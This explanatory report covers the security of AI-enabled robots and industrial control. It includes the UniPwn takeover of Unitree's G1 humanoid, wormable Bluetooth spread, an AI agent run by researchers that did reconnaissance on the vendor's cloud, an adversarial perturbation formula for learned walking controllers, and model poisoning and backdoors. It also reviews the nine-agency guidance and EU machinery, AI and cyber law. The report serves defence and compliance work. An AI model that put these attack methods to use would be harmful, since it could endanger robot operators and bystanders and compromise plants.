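### When the compromised computer can walk

Unlike an office laptop, the computer that Laflamme took over controls the G1's motors. He warns that an attacker could spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the onboard vision models and switch off collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so it could injure someone by walking into them. None of the researchers reports such an accident.

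A humanoid robot is also harder to shut down safely. A plant's safety system can usually close a valve or cut the power to a motor, but a humanoid that loses power while walking falls over and may land on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Security staff who discover that an intruder has gained access to the robot need a procedure for getting it to sit or hang in a support before they disconnect it.

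A robot can also attack other computers from inside the building. Mayoral-Vilches installed an AI agent on the G1 and had it examine Unitree's own cloud service. The agent found the readable private key and listed possible attacks. The server rejected a login without credentials, and the team did not use the key for ethical reasons, so the experiment demonstrated only reconnaissance.

Other robots nearby are easier targets because they have the same flaws. Makris and Finisterre describe UniPwn as wormable, meaning an infected robot can search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. If each infected robot took ten minutes to infect one more, a single infected robot in a warehouse of 32 would lead to all 32 being infected in 50 minutes. This is a worst case, since walls, distance and switched-off robots would slow the spread. Laflamme tested his own version on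 only two robots in one room, and Unitree's cloud fix has since broken that exact method.

Separating the plant's networks doesn't prevent this kind of spread. Bluetooth connects robots directly, bypassing the firewall, so in IEC 62443 terms it is an unplanned conduit. A robot that walks from one hall to another can also carry the infection beyond the first robot's radio range. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches advises disabling Bluetooth, though he adds that owners have to hack the robot themselves to secure it properly.

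### Controls that would have prevented the flaws

| Flaw | Control |
|---|---|
| All robots share one Bluetooth key | A separate key for each device, stored in a protected chip |
| A fixed word is enough to log in | Authenticated setup, for example with a code printed on the robot and a button the owner must press |
| The robot runs text from the Wi-Fi fields as commands | Input checks, and a setup program without root rights |
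| The cloud service gives out other customers' keys | A check that the account owns the robot |
| The chatbot's upload function can write to any folder | A login, and a single permitted folder |
| Outsiders can alter firmware updates | Signed updates |
| The robot sends reports without the owner's knowledge | Documented data flows and an off switch |

If each robot has its own key, a stolen key exposes only that robot. But the factory has to generate and record every key, and a workshop that replaces a circuit board has to issue a new key. The service that holds the keys also needs as much protection as the robots, as the cloud flaw of 2026 showed.

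Signed updates address a weakness that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded in February 2026. According to NVD (2026), attackers could obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update so that the robot would still accept it. The problem appeared to affect all the company's current products, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. Unlike encryption, which only hides an update's contents, a signature proves who made the update. The manufacturer signs with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot stores only a public key for checking signatures. Someone who takes a robot apart can read the public key but can't sign an update with it.

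Signed updates would not have stopped UniPwn, because the attacker gave commands to software that was already running. Makris warns that an attacker could hide a program in the startup routine and block new firmware. It would help after an attack if the robot also checked its software at every start, because the check could detect the changed routine.

Documentation of the robot's data flows would list every server it contacts, what it sends and why. A customer could compare that list with the firewall's log to find unexplained connections. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also imposes duties on manufacturers for flaws like these.

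Other robot makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics describes a new database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of its 255 records on robots, 167 (65.5%) concern flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records on AI software. The database contains only disclosed flaws, so it probably over-represents robots that researchers can afford.

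### What machine-learning defences would have added

Defences specific to machine learning would have done almost nothing against these attacks. Even if a model has had adversarial training, an attacker with root access can replace it, feed it false sensor readings, or ignore its output and command the motors directly. Testing for backdoors before delivery can't detect a model installed later. A signature on the model file would help if the attacker can't disable the program that checks it.

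A detector trained on the robot's normal movements might detect unusual behaviour if it ran on a separate computer. It would raise false alarms, as detectors in water plants do, and someone would have to decide how a walking robot should respond to each alarm. Fixed limits on speed and force in the motor drives are simpler and more dependable, as long as the main computer can't change them. They would restrict both an intruder and a faulty model, though a limit low enough to prevent every injury might leave the robot too weak to catch itself when it stumbles.

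Machine-learning defences become more important once the ordinary flaws are gone. Many legged robots walk with a learned controller, a neural network that turns joint angles, body tilt and sometimes camera images into motor commands. An attacker who cannot get into the computer can still try to disturb these inputs. Because each movement affects the next, the attacker looks for a sequence of small changes instead of a single one:

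maximise tilt(δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_T) subject to ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every step *t*

Here, tilt is the largest angle the body reaches during *T* steps, and each δ_t is a small push or false reading. An attacker could search for the sequence in a simulator, much as Pasikhani and colleagues trained software to find damaging delays in a mixing plant. The patches in *Beyond Crash* have already misled a learned controller that steers a vehicle, but those results can't be applied to a walking robot, which has different sensors and has to keep its balance.

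Developers can train a controller against such sequences, which may also make it steadier on rough ground. But these attacks have to work through a moving robot's sensors, whereas UniPwn needed only a Bluetooth connection and a key that was the same in every robot. A manufacturer with a limited security budget should therefore fix the setup, keys and updates before it pays for a more robust controller.

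## What nine agencies ask of operators and suppliers

Most buyers of a robot like the G1 can't take it apart to find out what it sends to its manufacturer, but they can ask before signing the contract. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine security agencies published on 3 December 2025, explains what to ask. CISA and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

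The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Unlike European law, it creates no binding duties. It affects manufacturers mainly through their customers. If a water company copies one of its recommendations into a call for tenders, a maker of pumps or controllers has to meet it or lose the order. BP and five companies that sell security products, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the text. Those five could gain sales from its recommendations for more monitoring.

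| Principle | Some of its concrete demands |
|---|---|
| 1. Understand AI | Keep language models out of safety decisions; train staff to work without the AI |
| 2. Consider AI use in the OT domain | Push data out of the plant network; make demands of suppliers; keep a fallback |
| 3. Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities; test away from production first |
| 4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Involve people in critical decisions; log the AI under its own identity |

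Operators should first check whether an established technology would do the job. A fixed alarm on a bearing's temperature, for instance, needs no training data or retraining. The NSA (2025) advised operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. One reason is that these models can hallucinate, or invent a plausible but false answer. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An engineer can test an interlock by repeating the same readings and expecting the same result, but a language model may pass such a test once and fail it the next time.

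The rule clearly covers a language model that decides whether to close a safety valve. It is less clear when an operator asks an assistant whether a boiler is safe to restart and follows its answer, because the operator formally makes the decision but the judgement comes from the model. The agencies count false information given to decision-makers among the risks, so a careful manufacturer would have the assistant display the readings and the written procedure instead of a verdict. The agencies set no equally firm rule for predictive models and warn only that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

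### Pushing data out of the plant

The easiest way to supply a model with plant data is to give it an account on the historian. Anyone who takes over the AI system then has a permanent way into the OT network. The agencies prefer a push-based architecture, which could work like this:

1. A server inside the OT network selects the readings that the model needs.
2. It sends them to a staging server in a buffer network between the plant and the offices.
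3. The AI system collects them there and has no login for anything further inside.
4. Its recommendation goes to a person, who decides whether to change anything in the plant.

A firewall can refuse connections from outside, but replies still come back over any connection opened by a device inside. A vendor's cloud service could deliver commands in those replies. A data diode, one of the tools listed in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), uses hardware to pass data in one direction only, so no reply can get in.

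This arrangement makes maintenance harder, because new software for the sending server needs a separate, controlled way in. A model that adjusts the process is better placed inside the plant network, since its commands have to reach the controller. A model outside the plant will still receive any forged readings along with the real ones, because pushing data out doesn't verify it. The agencies also warn that a central store of operational data can help attackers plan a more targeted attack.

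### People, fallbacks and logs

When a model only makes recommendations, the plant can handle them through its existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about models that control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They want operators to limit such control unless a person is involved.

Nobody can approve every command in a control loop that runs several times a second. The agencies therefore suggest defining when a person has to step in, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state. A model might adjust a furnace's set point by up to 5 degrees on its own but need approval for anything larger. The limit should be set in the PLC, where the model can't change it.

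Every process that uses AI should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should define when it does so. In the furnace example, the PLC could go back to a fixed set point if the model's values stopped arriving or left the permitted range. The manufacturer then has to keep the conventional control program in the product and test the changeover, including mid-batch.

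Manual operation is a less dependable fallback, because staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it. The agencies recommend training staff to check the model's output against other sensors or their own senses. A plant could also run without the model for one shift a month, which would test the staff and the fallback.

The AI's identity in the logs should be distinct from those of users and ordinary machines, for the same reason that an engineering agent needs its own user name. A separate account also lets the plant block the AI without locking anyone else out. Older equipment makes this difficult. CISA notes that operators in some plants share privileged accounts and that OT logs often record very little. A plant with such equipment could send the AI's commands through a gateway that records them before passing them on.

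### What buyers should demand

CISA and its partners tell operators to demand the following from OT suppliers. The last column gives the likely difficulty for the supplier.

| Demand | What the supplier provides | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of embedded AI | Details of AI features in the contract | Purchased components may contain models too |
| SBOM and origin of the model | A list of components, the models' supply chain and where they run | Sub-suppliers may keep training data secret |
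| Notice of unsafe behaviour | A warning if the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately | Almost any language model sometimes gives bad advice |
| Limits on the use of plant data | Rules for storage, location, encryption and transmission | Less data for improving the model |
| Operation without the cloud | A version that runs on site or without constant internet access | Less computing power and slower updates |
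| A way to switch the AI off | Controls in the operator's hands | The product has to work without it |

Asking suppliers to report unsafe behaviour goes further than ordinary vulnerability reporting, because a model can give dangerous advice without any software flaw or attacker. Taken literally, the request would require suppliers to warn buyers about every language model on the day of sale. Siemens, for example, already says that it can't guarantee correct PLC code. A workable contract would define which cases suppliers must report, such as a recommendation outside a machine's rated limits, and set a deadline.

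The off switch is probably the most valuable item on the list. If researchers publish a way to mislead a model, retraining and testing a new one may take months, but the customer can switch the function off the same day. The G1 would not meet this demand for its reporting, because it restarts the reporting programs when someone stops them.

A large grid operator can negotiate these terms, but a small waterworks that buys a standard controller will probably have to accept what the supplier offers. Manufacturers could help by publishing one set of answers for all customers, which would also spare them a different questionnaire for every tender.

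### A bill of materials for a model

In December 2025, the agencies treated the minimum contents of an SBOM as the same for AI as for any other software, and pointed to early ideas from the G7 countries for possible additions. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) turned these ideas into a list of 50 elements in May, grouped into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the system, its models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

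Suppose a warehouse robot's camera uses a public image model that the robot's maker has trained further. The SBOM lists the public model under "lineage". If researchers later find a backdoor in that model, the maker can search its SBOMs for every product derived from it. The dataset provenance entry describes where the training images came from and how they were collected and labelled, which helps a buyer judge how easily an outsider could have poisoned them.

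The SBOM also gives a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A technician can calculate the hash of the file in the robot and compare the two. Like a signature, this check would reveal a substituted model only if the intruder didn't control the program that performs it. A model that was already poisoned when the maker released it will still match its hash. An anomaly detector needs a new hash each time the plant retrains it. If the SBOM's author has no access to the model file, which is likely when a manufacturer rents a language model from a cloud provider, the hash entry should be "unknown".

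The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding the system's level of autonomy to its list of elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM). This would help in assessing the damage from a compromise, but the group left it out because countries may deal with it differently. The buyer of an engineering agent therefore has to ask separately whether it can act without approval. The list is voluntary, and the group considers an SBOM insufficient unless the user connects it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops.

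The December guidance has no revised edition in its version history, but its advice on SBOMs now has to be read with these later documents. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general list in July. The Australian agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), says this list applies to all software and AI systems may need additional elements. A manufacturer should therefore start with the general list and add the G7 elements for its models.

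### The generator example, with controls

The fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures also aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure that multiplies availability, speed and quality. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must come with enough context for operators to act on them.

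The targets of cutting downtime by a quarter and raising effectiveness by 10% are hard to reconcile. If a generator is down 5% of the time, cutting downtime by a quarter raises its availability from 95% to 96.25%, an improvement of 1.3%. To reach 10% through downtime alone, the generator would initially have to be out of service 29% of the time. Unless the company expects large gains in speed or quality, it should correct the target before judging the model by it.

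"Rare" also needs to be quantified. Suppose a company has 20 generators, and the model checks each one daily and correctly predicts three failures a year. If 1% of the checks produce a false alarm, there will be about 73 false alarms a year and three real warnings. To keep false alarms from outnumbering real warnings, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.04%. Elsewhere, the agencies tell operators to make this comparison, but they don't do so in the example.

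The only risk the agencies list is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure could be worse, and an attacker who can alter the sensor readings might cause either. The controls below combine the agencies' example of how to monitor such a system with their other principles.

| Stage | Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The plant pushes readings out, and the model can only read them | An intruder uses the AI system to reach the generator |
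| Prediction | A statistical check flags unusual predictions of downtime | The model suddenly fails or someone manipulates it |
| Recommendation | An engineer checks another sensor before approving the work | The company replaces a sound part |
| Logging | The system records times, inputs and outputs under the AI's own identity | Nobody can reconstruct a wrong decision |
| Fallback | Regular inspections and the generator's conventional protection continue | The model misses a failure |
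| Contract | The supplier reports unsafe behaviour and lets the company switch the AI off | The company learns of a known problem too late |

The statistical check compares each prediction with the usual range. If the model normally predicts 8 to 12 hours of downtime and suddenly predicts 40, someone should investigate. A slow shift, such as one caused by gradual poisoning, could still go unnoticed. The agencies also recommend regular red teaming, in which specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses.

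The fallback may conflict with the savings target. Part of the 15% reduction in maintenance costs would probably come from fewer inspections, but the company would rely on those inspections to catch a failure that the model misses. The company should decide which inspections to keep before it calculates the savings.

### Is IEC 62443 enough?

Some experts think existing standards already deal with most of this. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), says companies following IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits permit only the communication that engineers have explicitly allowed, so the network blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless they allow it.

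The same article cites an IBM survey that lends this some support. In the survey, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. But these breaches occurred in company-wide IT, not on the plant floor.

Reynolds is right about attacks that need a forbidden connection. A strict firewall would have stopped the G1's reports to its servers in China, for example, but it would not stop attacks that use permitted inputs. A sticker reaches a camera as light, a forged tank level can arrive over an approved conduit, and an engineer willingly uploads the manual that contains the hidden instruction.

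Segmentation can also fail to isolate a network. Reynolds compares zones and conduits to zero trust, an approach in which a request isn't granted access merely because it comes from inside the network. CISA and four other US departments and agencies adapted zero trust to OT in their April 2026 guide, which they aligned with IEC 62443. They assume that an attacker is already inside, and warn that "segmentation alone is not foolproof" because people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure networks or write access rules that are too broad. They advise against buying components whose security depends on isolation alone. The guide doesn't mention AI, but this advice also applies to a camera or robot that accepts commands without a login because its maker expects a protected network.

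The ISA asks for more than its former president does. *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*, a blog post from the society's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), presents IEC 62443 as the foundation for securing industrial AI and calls for controls against model drift, bias and adversarial manipulation from the start.

CISA and its partners also note that international technical standards for AI are mostly suited to IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in OT. They list three documents on AI security from the European standards body ETSI but leave operators to work out how far these apply to a plant.

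Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, gives his own view as secretary of the committee whose working group develops IEC 62443. He agrees that AI in manufacturing still has to meet the current standards. But he points out that classic security assumes fixed roles, reproducible incidents and patches, while AI agents can change roles, their failures may not be repeatable, and fixing them may require retraining the whole model. He considers security standards for manufacturing that relies heavily on AI more urgent than those for functional safety, and further behind.

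In May 2026, eleven parts of IEC 62443 were being developed or revised, none with AI in its title. Work had also begun on a separate series for industrial agents. According to other slides from the same workshop, which NIST published, no standards exist for AI agents in production or for foundation models (large general-purpose models) in industrial settings.

IEC 62443 is still the right place to start, because it addresses many of the ordinary flaws that let researchers take over Unitree's robots. But a buyer can learn little from compliance about how a model will respond to a misleading input that the network allows through. The agencies ask operators to test AI on separate infrastructure and then on realistic equipment before it goes into production, but they set no pass marks. For now, buyers and suppliers have to agree on their own criteria, such as how many altered images a camera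 must still classify correctly, or how quickly a conventional controller must take over when the model fails.

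## European law for a machine whose safety depends on a trained model

The nine agencies can only give advice, but anyone who sells a machine in the European Union must comply with binding law. The Machinery Regulation is meant to prevent injuries. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software and connect to other devices. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, with strict rules for those it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, lawmakers removed most of the AI Act's rules for machines. Additions to the Machinery Regulation are to replace them.

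Suppose a company builds a robot cell in which an arm lifts castings into a machine tool. The cell has no fence. A camera above it feeds images to a trained model, and the arm stops when the model detects a person inside a marked area. The company trained the model before the sale, and the model doesn't keep learning in the customer's factory. The cell has a network connection for maintenance and updates.

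| Rules | Cell sold in July 2027 | Cell sold in February 2028 | Cell sold in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including its cybersecurity rules | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act: all other duties | Do not apply | Apply | Apply |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | Only if the Commission acts early | Only if the Commission acts early | Due by 2 August 2028 |
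| Article 15 of the AI Act, directly | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The rules that apply to an individual cell depend on when the manufacturer first supplies it, not on when it was designed. A company that sells the same design throughout this period may therefore have to change it twice.

### What applies from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements that every machine must meet, two of which deal with cybersecurity.

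Under section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed, and it must record evidence of any intervention. In the robot cell, the critical items include the model file, the boundaries of the marked area and the confidence threshold for detecting a person. Unitree's 2025 Bluetooth setup, which let a stranger nearby take over a robot, would probably not comply with this section.

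Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The cell must log the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale and keep each log for five years. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within a defined task and movement space, keep data on their safety decisions for a year and remain correctable at all times.

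The manufacturer must also prepare technical documentation. If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data, and how the company developed, tested and validated the system. An authority can therefore ask how the company trained the camera model long before any AI-specific requirements apply.

A customer can also become legally responsible. Suppose the foundry retrains the model on its own images, which the manufacturer had not planned for, and the new version fails to detect people in heat-resistant suits. If the change creates a new hazard that requires extra guards or protective devices and a modified safety control system, the law treats the foundry as the manufacturer of the modified cell. Retraining that the manufacturer planned does not have this effect.

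### Does a finished model still "evolve"?

Manufacturers check the compliance of most machines themselves, but for some they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Union requires this for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

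The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The camera model learned during training but no longer changes, and the consequences depend on whether that is enough:

| Interpretation | Camera sold separately as a safety component | Camera built into the cell by its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model counts as self-evolving | Notified body obligatory | Notified body obligatory for the camera system |
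| Only a model that keeps learning counts | Notified body obligatory unless the manufacturer follows standards that cover all relevant requirements | The manufacturer's own assessment is probably enough |

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad interpretation. In its view, the risk comes from learned rather than programmed behaviour, whether or not the learning continues. This makes sense as safety policy, because a model that has stopped learning can still overlook a person. But Intertek sells such assessments, and the wording of Annex III only partly supports its reading. Under the annex, manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests changes after the sale.

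The answer also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component, or is itself the machine, and the product must undergo outside assessment. If a built-in camera whose model no longer learns doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it probably isn't high-risk, and the AI requirements planned for 2028 would not cover it. A manufacturer could then avoid both the outside assessment and the AI requirements by switching off learning before delivery, although the camera could still overlook a person.

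The Commission is writing a guide to the regulation that could clarify this, though the guide will not be binding. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that only draft chapters have appeared so far. Until there is a clear answer, the company building the cell would be wise to involve a notified body, because a wrong guess could force it to withdraw cells it has already delivered.

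The notified body can either examine the documentation and test a specimen, assess the company's quality system, or check each unit. Whichever procedure the company chooses, the model's safety is difficult to measure. Engineers commonly design a function that stops the machine when someone enters its cell to have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, but that figure covers faults in the control system, not people the model overlooks. If people enter the cell ten times an hour and the model misses one entry in 100,000, it will overlook someone about once in 10,000 hours, which is a hundred times the limit for control system faults. The company may need to add a laser scanner as a second safeguard.

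### Article 15 and the change of July 2026

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It is unusual among product laws in naming attacks on trained models. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components
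- evasion
- attacks on confidentiality, which can include model extraction
- the exploitation of flaws in the model

Article 15 sets no pass marks. It also leaves prompt injection unnamed, though one can reasonably treat it as a manipulated input.

Machinery was originally in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 15 would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to Section B. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply to products in that section, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which lawmakers empower it to adopt without a full legislative procedure. The additions must reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's other technical requirements,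 such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents.

No such delegated act existed on 6 August 2026, when EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) described them as still to come. EUROGIP is a French organisation that follows European policy on occupational risks. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two, so one adopted after that date could hardly have been in force by early October. The acts have to apply by 2 August 2028, so the Commission must submit them by early June 2028, or by early April if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period. If it waits that long, manufacturers will have only a few months to comply after seeing the final text.

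The table shows how far each law would address attacks on the robot cell.

| Attack | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | Article 15, as a model for the 2028 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the model file | Covered by section 1.1.9 | Covered by the duty to protect integrity | Covered |
| A pattern on clothing hides a person (evasion) | Covered by section 1.2.1 if reasonably foreseeable | Part of the manufacturer's risk assessment | Named |
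| Someone poisons the training images | Not mentioned; covered at most indirectly | Covered in part by the duty to check purchased components | Named |
| A competitor copies the model (extraction) | Not covered unless it leads to a hazard | Covered in part by the duty to protect confidential data | Named in general terms |

Evasion is already hard to call unforeseeable, because research on how to mislead cameras has been published. The delegated acts will therefore probably make the biggest difference for poisoning, which happens before the machine exists and is barely covered by the current machinery rules.

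The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component in the AI Act. A model that only improves performance, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The camera in the robot cell clearly qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. A second model that inspects the castings for cracks normally would not qualify. If that model also decided how firmly the arm grips a 20 kg casting, the company would have to consider what happens when the model is wrong.

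### Less duplication, or a gap?

The main argument for moving machinery was that manufacturers would otherwise have to comply with two overlapping laws. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, however, the assessment under a product's own law already included the AI requirements for products in Section A. EUROGIP therefore probably overstates the relief when it expects that the manufacturer of a vision system that detects people will no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer still benefits from having one main law and one set of authorities, which matters most to small companies without a legal department.

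The opposing concern is that machines will have no specific AI requirements until the delegated acts apply. The gap could last more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, but the move to Section B is only one cause. The same amending regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for products that stayed in Section A, from August 2027 to August 2028. A new cell first sold in July 2027 would not have had to comply with Article 15 even under the original timetable. One first sold in February 2028 would have had to, but no longer does.

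The move makes it less certain when the AI requirements will start to apply to machinery. Products that remain in Section A will be subject to them from 2 August 2028 even if the Commission does nothing more, but for machinery the requirements depend on the Commission finishing its work. Lawmakers gave the Commission a deadline to avoid a legal gap, but they did not provide for Article 15 to apply directly to machines if the Commission misses it.

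It is also unclear what will happen to existing designs. Under the AI Act, if a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules applied, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. This exception covers duties under the AI Act, so the company can't rely on it to keep selling its 2027 cell in September 2028 without meeting new requirements in the Machinery Regulation, unless the Commission includes a similar exception.

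The list of AI Act rules that the Commission has to carry over omits Article 25(4), among others. That article requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. A robot maker that buys its camera model needs such an agreement to find out about the training data. Annex III is poorly suited to imposing this duty on a software supplier because it sets requirements for the design of machines, so the robot maker will have to negotiate the same terms itself.

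### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to almost any product with software that can connect to a device or network. This includes the robot cell, whether or not its AI is high-risk. The act takes effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents affecting the product, with the same first two deadlines. The duty also covers products sold before the rest of the act applies, including the cell from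 July 2027.

Suppose a thief wears a patterned jacket that stops the camera from detecting him. The manufacturer would probably have to report the case, because the act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness in a model. It would not have to report a researcher's laboratory demonstration of the same jacket, because nobody has exploited the weakness maliciously. The manufacturer would still need a way to receive the researcher's findings and act on them. Unitree had no such process when researchers first contacted the company in 2025.

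The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, so they cover the cell sold in February 2028. The manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks, deliver the cell in a secure configuration, draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long customers can expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Five years of support would be difficult to justify for a cell that should run for 15 years. The manufacturer must also tell the buyer the month and year in which support ends.

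These duties are hard to apply to trained models. The act requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but researchers have found ways to mislead practically every kind of image model, so a literal reading would keep almost any such camera off the market. Because the duty depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, a more sensible reading is that the company must show why an attack is unlikely to cause harm in this cell, for example because a laser scanner also stops the arm. The act also requires companies to remedy vulnerabilities without delay. When retraining would take months, the company may first have to tell customers to run the arm slowly or put up a fence.

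Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The system must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. It is unclear how much this rule helps machine manufacturers now that Article 15 no longer applies to machines directly. The Commission could resolve this by including the same rule in its delegated acts.

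### The dispute over the starting date

Four industry associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and material-handling equipment, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they wanted sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 to apply only from 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act. They also wanted the rules on self-evolving systems to apply no sooner than 24 months after the Commission had finished interpreting them. A later version of their paper dropped the request on AI and put the cost of the cybersecurity rules at more than €1 million per platform architecture.

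ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, strongly opposed the first request. It argued that postponing outside assessment would create more uncertainty and probably lead to unsafe, non-compliant machines, and that Annex I is already clear about self-evolving behaviour. On cybersecurity, IBF Solutions reports that ETUC believes companies that have been unwilling to prepare since the rules were announced would not prepare if given more time.

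The manufacturers have a reasonable case on cybersecurity. A company that redesigns its controller for January 2027 may have to revise it for December of that year, and the standards it needs to follow are late. The unions are right that the hazard exists whether or not the standards are ready, and manufacturers have known the text since June 2023. But ETUC's claim that Annex I is clear is hard to accept when a testing company has to argue at length over whether a finished model falls under it.

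In April 2026, the Commission told its expert group that it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules, according to the draft minutes (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). The July amendment left the date of 20 January 2027 unchanged.

### Standards that are still missing

A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows such a standard can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the manufacturer has to develop its own solution and show that the solution is adequate.

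| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existing machinery standards, about 670 under review | Mostly conventional machine safety | Review nearly complete in April 2026; restrictions to be added where AI or other new requirements are not covered |
| EN 50742 | Protection against corruption, for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | Public inquiry completed in February 2026; publication planned for October 2026 |
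| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems, for Article 15 | A draft for the AI Act |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security requirements for AI models and systems | Published, but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act |

The European Commission hopes to publish the reference to EN 50742 before January 2027. Even if it succeeds, manufacturers will have very little time to adapt. The standard may help the company protect its model file, but this does not make the model more resistant to misleading inputs.

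The European Union allows machine makers to use the AI Act's harmonised standards for AI until equivalent machinery standards exist. This helps only once the AI Act's standards are available, and lawmakers cited their delay as a reason for postponing the Act's requirements.

ETSI EN 304 223, published around the start of 2026, is useful in the meantime. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and include tracking and protecting models and data, securing the supply chain, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. The company could use the standard as a checklist for its camera model and to decide what to ask suppliers. However, complying with it creates no legal presumption of conformity, and it doesn't specify how many altered images a camera has to classify correctly.

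If the company uses a camera system with a type-examination certificate under the old directive, the certificate remains valid until it expires, but the camera must still meet the new requirements. According to the European Commission, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only cybersecurity, only AI safety, or both.

### Penalties and the signature

Under the Machinery Regulation, each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. Member states must notify the Commission of their rules by 20 October 2026. Authorities can also require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous machine, which may cost more than a fine.

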